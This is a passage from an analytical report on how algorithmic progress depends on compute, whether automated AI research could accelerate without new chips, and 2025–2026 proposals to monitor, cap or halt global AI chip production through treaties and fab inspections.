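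Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing a small language model's modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy.

Most of the modern components each improved training efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes that couldn't be tested, such as better data, brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

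They found a likely explanation by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the scale of 2023 training runs and estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed there by a factor of 352.

Another change also helped large runs more than small ones. Developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on, and correcting this gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to about 3,360-fold, and the two changes accounted for 88 percent of the doublings in that total. In a very small training run, the total gain might be only 20-fold. By the paper's estimate, Moore's law would have given a 32-fold gain over ten years, so a developer who never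 moved beyond small runs would have gained more from cheaper chips than from better methods.

If this is right, a halt in chip production would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in computing power. Developers couldn't use methods that help only in training runs too large for their existing hardware, and they might not discover those methods at all, because they show little benefit in small tests.

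The evidence has large gaps, though. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the biggest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023. Engineers have spent years learning to scale up transformers but not LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for a similar effect and found it negligible. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier study looked for a steady change over time in how much models gain from more data and parameters. Its formula could easily miss a single large jump such as the arrival of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two kinds of network directly, which is better evidence about that jump but doesn't show that future improvements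 will work the same way.

This result also makes past rates of progress less reliable for forecasting. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern transformers improves by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but only because the training runs keep growing. The same series is always twice as efficient as a plain transformer of the same size, so it shows no improvement over time by that comparison.

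Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what could happen if compute stopped growing. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Researchers usually assume that capability equals A × T. In an extreme alternative, it equals min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both start at 10, capability is 100 under either formula. If A then rises to 100 while T stays at 10, capability rises to 1,000 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second.

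They also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academics and the Chinese developers with fewer chips already do to some extent. One piece of evidence for this comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, though GPT-2 is a fixed target and now a very modest one.

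People who tune the training of one small model may find tricks that don't help elsewhere, so their progress doesn't prove that the best models would keep improving at the same rate. But it makes a complete stall look unlikely. After a halt, methods would more plausibly improve more slowly, as researchers moved toward whatever still worked on the chips they had.

### What happens when research has more workers but no more chips

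Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of the models it released, and the rest went to experiments and other training runs. If AI systems took over much of the research, a company could have far more researchers but the same number of chips for testing their ideas.

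Whether this would limit progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relationship with a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is total research effort, K is research compute and L is research labor, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. When σ is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

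Suppose compute and labor both start at 1 and have equal weight (γ = 0.5), so research effort is also 1. Labor then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. With a low elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. More labor could not raise it above 2. With a high elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, and more labor would keep raising it without limit.

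| Elasticity (σ) | Effort after labor rises tenfold | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | About 300 |
| 1 | 3.2 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | None |

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed of progress also depends on whether ideas get harder to find and how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers could in principle improve AI faster and faster on fixed compute. If it is below 1, this could happen only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce runaway progress. They consider that fairly implausible.

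### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If companies respond to such a change by moving heavily from labor to compute, the two must be good substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

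But a company may need experiments close to the size of its best models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that labor couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

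So the same data imply that ten times as much labor would either multiply research effort by 4.6 or leave it unchanged, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 yearly observations, from four companies. The headcounts include salespeople and managers, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio of research to training compute for every company and year, based on a single report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI suggests a far higher ratio, although the two sources may define research differently. An error of the same factor for every company and year wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the ratio over time would. The second estimate would be affected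 most, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same level every year.

Whitfill and Wu say their results stay qualitatively similar when they change the data or method. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 would theoretically rule out runaway progress, but the difference between 0.89 and 1 may hardly matter in practice, and would matter far less than a drop to near zero. The limit in the example is about 300 times the original research effort, and AI could change enormously before reaching it.

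Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and compute each team gets, then measure how much each team achieves. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Could software alone speed up AI?

If AI systems could keep improving their own software on existing chips, a halt in chip production might have little effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this is possible. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

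Such a workforce would still face diminishing returns, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues measure this with a number called r, the return to research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvements enlarges the AI workforce enough to make the next round faster, while progress gradually slows if r is below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

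Compute is one possible limit on AI progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause explosive AI progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They reply that researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. Each useful experiment would then need less compute.

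Better algorithms let a company run each experiment with less compute, but Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvements go into frontier models. If experiments and frontier models both become twice as efficient, the company still can't run any more experiments at the scale of its best model.

Chan and colleagues give another argument for a large speed-up: progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so having far more or faster researchers should speed it up a lot. That doesn't follow if labor and compute are poor substitutes, because losing researchers can then hurt progress much more than adding them helps. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth reduces research effort by 82 percent, while raising it tenfold less than doubles research effort.

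Even if compute were no obstacle, current AI systems may not help researchers enough to start such an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that making methods 1 percent more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For progress to sustain itself, that gain must raise research productivity by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per index point.

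Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

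This suggests that AI progress wasn't self-sustaining over that period, but the margin is narrow. The 15 percent threshold assumes that r is about 1. With the range of r that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would be between 8 and 13 percent, and 9 percent might be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. AI companies were also adding chips quickly at the time, and the same models might speed up research less if compute stopped growing.

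Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase as AI takes over more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. But in a test of speeding up training for a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, then almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent. This is only one task, but the result fits the idea that AI systems quickly use up the easy discoveries.

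Research could also be held up by tasks that only people can do, or by the largest training runs, which can take three months or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the tasks that only people can do. Its model deliberately leaves out compute limits, though the paper notes that compute for experiments could hold back progress. A favorable result from such a model is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under a chip halt.

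Software improvements on existing chips seem likely to speed up AI progress somewhat, but the evidence that they would cause an explosion is weak. Estimates of r come from years in which companies kept adding compute, and the only direct estimates of how well labor can replace compute contradict each other. The argument that limited compute would stop an explosion is no stronger. It assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, and nobody outside the AI companies has good data on whether they must.

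### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI reportedly used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 still scored much higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, reaching 2.65 in its strongest setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The best models normally improve by about that much in a year.

Going by the average for the Llama families, a developer would need about 28 times as much compute to gain that much without better methods. GPT-5 used less compute than the model it is compared with, so its methods must have been worth more than a 28-fold increase in compute. At a rate of sixfold a year, half a year of progress in methods should be worth only about a 2.4-fold increase.

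Reasoning probably explains most of the difference. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, while GPT-5 was, and adding reasoning may have helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Dividing 28 by 10 leaves 2.8, close to the expected 2.4. The match is partly luck, since using a different Llama family would change the 28 to anything from about 16 to more than 100. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, also suggests that reasoning made a large difference, because it had already scored 2.28 in its strongest setting, well above GPT-4.5.

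GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a developer can make a much better model without a larger training run. Capping single training runs at the size of GPT-4.5's would not have prevented it. GPT-5 is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have made the same progress without new chips. OpenAI's data center power roughly tripled in 2025, and the company needed chips for the experiments behind GPT-5, for the final training run, and for serving a model that can compute at length before each answer. With only the chips it had at the end of 2024, OpenAI might still have produced GPT-5, but probably later or for fewer users.

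## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to monitor or halt AI chip production

Since mid-2025, several groups have worked out how governments could limit the world's supply of AI chips. Unlike US export controls, which target particular rivals, these plans would bind every country, including the United States. Most come from MIRI or build on its work. MIRI's researchers fear that AI much more capable than people would cause human extinction. The plans share Branwen's 2012 premise that governments can control a few huge factories more easily than software, but they differ on whether those factories should close.

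### What each plan asks of the fabs

The most detailed plan would keep the fabs open. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to submit all code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 operations.

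These limits are low. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and the run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used three times the allowed amount. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the limit.

Scher and colleagues propose that any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, be kept in a declared building that inspectors could enter. They chose this size because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. The US export rule of November 2026 sets its limit for foreign data centers almost 50 times higher.

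Article VI of the draft covers chip production. A technical body would track every AI chip from the fab through packaging, testing and assembly until it was installed in a monitored data center, and would also monitor HBM production. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The treaty's executive council, initially only the United States and China, could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. The cap would allow replacement of old chips and slight expansion for approved uses, but not stockpiling.

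A complete ban on production appears only in the commentary on the article, as an alternative if monitoring fails or smuggling can't be controlled. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because the chips could run existing models.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling tools would need the whole council's consent. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a fab can keep producing for much longer, so a country that joined, built fabs and then left could go on making chips. The draft also restricts sales of ordinary "advanced" chips, defined as 28 nm or newer, to countries outside the treaty. Chipmakers reached that node around 2011, so the rule would cover many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

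Taiwan, which has most of the important fabs, could not easily sign a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan isn't a party to the nonproliferation treaty, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a plan that would stop production of new AI chips everywhere. They call it the Chip Production Moratorium. Its main attraction is that rival governments wouldn't need to know what anyone was doing with a new chip, only that nobody was making one. The paper also rates how ready the world is to carry out various measures at fabs:

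| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Shutting fabs down and verifying it | High |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspecting working fabs | Medium |
| Checking that new chips contain built-in controls | Low |

A "high" rating means no technical obstacle remains, and a "low" rating means nobody has a working prototype. By these ratings, governments could more easily verify that a fab has closed than that a running fab is obeying its cap.

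*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button that relies on quotas. Governments would agree on how many high-performance AI chips each country could make, and national regulators would license the manufacturers. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its license or its access to lithography machines and design software. Precedents include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for the manufacture of controlled drugs, and OPEC, the group of oil exporters. Neither is very encouraging, because the drug agency works within one country and is backed by police, and OPEC members have often pumped more oil than they agreed to.

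Some people would go further and dismantle the whole supply chain, including the chips already in data centers. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners to hand over unregistered chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to monitor former industry workers in case they secretly restarted production. This revives the remedy that Berglas proposed in 2008 and later abandoned, but targets mainly AI hardware rather than nearly all computers.

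The leading-edge fabs that make AI chips also make the processors for new phones and laptops, so consumers would lose more from dismantling than its supporters say. Supporters argue that consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved slowly in recent years. A stronger argument for dismantling is that it would slow down a country that cheated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke their treaty would still have chips and could start training quickly. If the chips and fabs were gone, it might need a decade or more to build new ones, which would give other countries time to react.

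### How inspectors would check a fab

A complete closure should be fairly easy to verify. Barnett and colleagues suggest using satellite images and electricity records. A large fab uses a lot of power and needs constant deliveries of wafers, chemicals and gases, so its owner would struggle to hide production. An owner who hoped to reopen would probably keep the clean rooms running, so some power use wouldn't prove cheating, but inspectors could settle doubtful cases by going inside.

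*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, calls it "simple" to stop the production of new AI chips. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to copy the supply chain. Stopping production is simple only for governments that have already agreed to do it. The estimate of a decade also looks too long for China, which already makes its own AI chips. A worldwide halt would therefore need inspectors in Chinese fabs as well as Taiwanese ones.

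Governments probably wouldn't want to close leading-edge fabs completely, because those fabs also make many other chips. But a fab that has switched from AI processors to phone processors looks the same from a satellite and may use just as much electricity. Inspectors would have to work inside the fab to verify a partial closure or a cap.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. Inspectors would compare the ledger with the factory's output and shipping records, much as drug regulators audit pharmaceutical plants. A separate register would track the equipment and materials that a secret fab would need, including EUV machines, photomasks, photoresists, special gases and packaging tools.

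Counting wafers wouldn't be enough, because the number of working chips also depends on yield. As an invented example, suppose each wafer holds 60 large AI dies and the fab reports a yield of 45 percent, or 27 working dies per wafer. If the true yield is 60 percent, each wafer produces 36. A fab that processes 10,000 wafers could then hide 90,000 working dies without falsifying its wafer count.

Inspectors could catch this at the next stages of production. Each AI chip normally needs its own stacks of HBM and advanced packaging, so any mismatch between the number of packaged chips and the reported dies and memory would need to be explained. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring these stages and logic die fabrication first, and also tracking key inputs such as EUV machines.

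They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It gave American and Soviet inspectors thirteen years of access to former missile sites. At some gates, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Such checks would be much less useful at a fab, because a suitcase can hold hundreds of AI processors. The treaty is therefore better evidence that rivals will accept inspectors than that inspectors would find hidden chips.

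### Telling AI chips from other chips

Scher and colleagues admit that no sharp line separates AI chips from others, though today's leading AI chips are easy to recognize. They have much more HBM than phone processors and many more circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic of neural networks. The proposed limit on clusters doesn't require a definition of AI chips because it counts total computing power from any kind of chip. The rules for fabs do require one, but Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written.

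A simple test based on HBM would already miss many AI chips, including about half of those Huawei is making in 2026. If the test is a limit on speed instead, designers can aim just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. A worldwide cap would give every chip designer a reason to do the same.

One way around this, which Barnett and colleagues mention, is to let fabs make only designs that inspectors have approved. Each design needs its own set of photomasks, so inspectors could compare the masks in use with the approved ones. Then a designer couldn't get a new chip into production just by staying under a numerical limit. But the inspectors would have to see some of the most valuable secrets of Apple, Nvidia and their competitors, and some inspectors would work for rival governments.

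### How far AI could advance without new chips

After a halt in production, effective compute could keep growing even as the number of working chips fell, because methods would still improve.

As a rough illustration, suppose that production stops, a tenth of the remaining AI chips fail each year, and better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After two years, 81 percent of the chips still work (0.9 × 0.9) and methods are nine times as efficient (3 × 3), so effective compute has grown about sevenfold (0.81 × 9). If the fabs had stayed open and the stock of chips had grown 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about 56-fold.

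Methods would probably improve more slowly without new chips. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold in two years. The table extends this projection.

| Assumption | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.5-fold a year, methods improve threefold | 7.5 | 56 | About 24,000 |
| No new chips, methods improve threefold | 2.7 | 7.3 | About 140 |
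| No new chips, methods improve 1.5-fold | 1.35 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

If chip fabs keep running, the world reaches 56 times today's effective compute in two years. Without new chips, this takes about four years if methods improve threefold a year, and more than thirteen if they improve 1.5-fold. A halt would therefore delay this by about two years at the faster rate or more than eleven at the slower one, and nobody has measured how fast methods improve during a halt.

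How quickly chips fail matters less, at least at first. The loss of a tenth a year is a guess, and it implies that half of the chips would still work after six and a half years. Scher and colleagues put the life of AI chips at only a few years, but during a halt owners would have good reason to repair and keep old ones. Even if 30 percent of chips failed every year, effective compute would grow 4.4-fold in two years if methods improved threefold a year.

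The example also leaves out several things that could speed up progress. Leading developers could take over other companies' chips, companies could install chips they had already bought, and a country might make chips in secret. But effective compute measures what developers can train, so it is a poor guide to how many people they can serve. A company with better methods but fewer chips might build a stronger model and still have to turn customers away.

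Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control over existing chips or research. The example makes this doubtful. Over ten years without new chips, effective compute would grow about 20,000-fold if methods improved threefold a year, and 20-fold at the slower rate. The delay would last decades only if methods almost stopped improving, or if dangerous AI needed vastly more compute than the world already has.

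### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. He thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because they all come from a few factories. Existing chips have spread to many owners, and governments that expect a treaty might secretly stockpile chips before it takes effect.

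Scher and colleagues estimate how long governments would need to register existing clusters of different sizes:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time until registration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 10 days |
| 100 | 100 days |
| 16 | Into the second year |
| 1 | Never |

Their draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 chips. By these estimates, most countries would miss the deadline for the smallest clusters. The biggest clusters matter most, though, and a data center with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide. Even a site inside a mountain with its own generators would need fuel. According to a calculation in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 10,000 chips would use about one tank truck of diesel a day.

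Better methods weaken a compute limit even if everyone obeys it. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would match the result of today's largest run in less than six years. If they cut it 60-fold a year, the highest published estimate for catching up with an existing model, that would take about 18 months. Governments would have to keep lowering both the training limit and the size of cluster that people could own without monitoring. At the threefold rate, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within about two and a half years.

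Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Developers could use only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best models, which would make restricting research more practical. But these restrictions are far more intrusive than inspecting fabs, and they lack much of the simplicity that made hardware controls attractive to regulators.

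Distributed training could let developers evade the limit on clusters. The chips in an ordinary large training run constantly exchange data, so developers connect them with very fast links, usually in one place. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work independently for longer and exchange much less data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Google DeepMind that reduced the bandwidth needed between groups by a factor of about 100, with similar results.

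If somebody linked 100 clusters of 16 H100s over the internet without losing speed, together they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week, compared with two years for one cluster. The chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025. The draft treaty counts linked clusters as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover the link. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, allowing only smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled group might disguise its traffic, and lower limits would affect more ordinary owners. Halting chip production would help by leaving fewer chips for sale.

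Controls built into the chips could reduce the need to find every cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing," in which a chip counts its operations and stops when it has used up its allowance, until the owner gets a new license. This comes closest to a way of pausing AI computing, since governments could stop chips already in use by refusing to renew their licenses. A version that relies on software updates might be ready within a year, but a capable owner could probably break it.

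Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 such mechanisms and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least developed. Fitting security hardware on a chip is easier than stopping a government that owns the chip from tampering with it. In one design, 10,000 tiny security blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

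A complete halt in production would hinder this work, because the world would keep using older chips that lack the new controls. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could add controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Otherwise, governments would have to choose between halting production early and waiting for a later generation of chips that they could monitor better.

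Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can tell in advance when control will become impossible. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, limits on training no longer contain it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, and no known method can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

### Cost, power and cheating

The most obvious objection to a moratorium is its economic cost. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect AI to improve, and a moratorium would make much of that investment worth less. Scher and colleagues reply that their treaty would let people keep using today's models and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

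They also argue that no economic benefit justifies even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is large, but the survey doesn't measure how much a treaty would reduce the danger. People who think the risk is tiny, or that the treaty would fail, have no reason to accept its economic cost.

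Other critics worry more about who would control the chips. Comparisons with uranium can mislead, because a government can verify that a power station isn't diverting uranium to bombs without monitoring how people use the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, and inspectors may have to examine that work to tell a harmless use from a forbidden one. Whoever ran such a system would have great power over the economy, and a government that was already becoming less democratic might use that power to stay in office permanently.

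Scher and colleagues accept that others could abuse their system, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built superintelligence and could control it, one to ten people might end up with unrivaled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. The draft treaty's provision for shared control is weak, because the United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, even if all other members objected.

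The objection applies less to halting fabs than to monitoring how people use chips, because inspectors at a closed fab learn nothing about anyone's computing. But a halt would make existing chips scarcer and more valuable, which would strengthen the few developers that already have the most. It would also preserve the American lead in hardware, which the Chinese government would have little reason to accept without something in return, such as a larger share of the chips still allowed.

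Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Under their proposed treaty, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking tools. Other members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force.

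Scher and colleagues acknowledge the counterexample of North Korea, which left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as chips that need regular approval from several countries, but leave them out of the draft.

A country that relied only on secret or defiant chip production would advance slowly at first. At its estimated 2026 rate, Huawei would need more than 20 years to make as much computing power as the world had at the end of 2025, though its output could grow greatly by 2030. Existing chips are a more immediate danger because a government with a hidden stockpile could start training at once. Stopping the fabs therefore protects better against later cheating than against cheating in the first year.

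### When a halt ends

A halt might store up progress that then arrives all at once. How large the surge would be depends on what governments had stopped.

Suppose governments banned large training runs for four years but let the fabs keep running. The stock of chips would grow about 39-fold, at 2.5-fold a year, and methods would improve 81-fold, at threefold a year. When the ban ended, developers could use about 3,200 times as much effective compute as when it began. If governments had also stopped chip production, the increase would be about 53-fold. If restrictions on research had also slowed the improvement of methods to 1.5-fold a year, it would be about threefold.

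A production cap is therefore a partial answer to this objection, which makes Scher and colleagues' choice to keep the fabs open riskier than it appears. Their draft allows for a cap but doesn't set one. They expect governments to lift restrictions only after researchers have spent years solving AI safety problems. They suggest that development might then continue in one internationally monitored project, which could release the stored-up compute gradually.

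Reopening the fabs would probably add less to a surge than the chips and methods already available. If there are 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, about 35 million would still work after a four-year halt. If the fabs could immediately return to their 2026 output of about 33 million a year, the stock would almost double in the first year, which is slower than it grew before the halt. But the fabs would need time to hire staff, restart machines and recover their yields. New designs could raise the figure, since chip designers might have kept working during the halt.

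### What governments have agreed so far

No government is known to have agreed to limit how many AI chips its factories make. US export controls restrict who can buy chips and tools, but do not cap world production. Existing rules on compute mostly require information. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The MIRI draft would ban training altogether at a tenth of that threshold.

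In 2023 the US government ordered developers to report large training runs, but it revoked the order in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developers agree. Ansari points out that none of these governments has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used.

The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose building on that agreement in six stages, starting with joint declarations and limited sharing of information about chips. Next, the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their data centers and notify each other of large training runs. Negotiations on monitoring chip production would begin only in the third stage.
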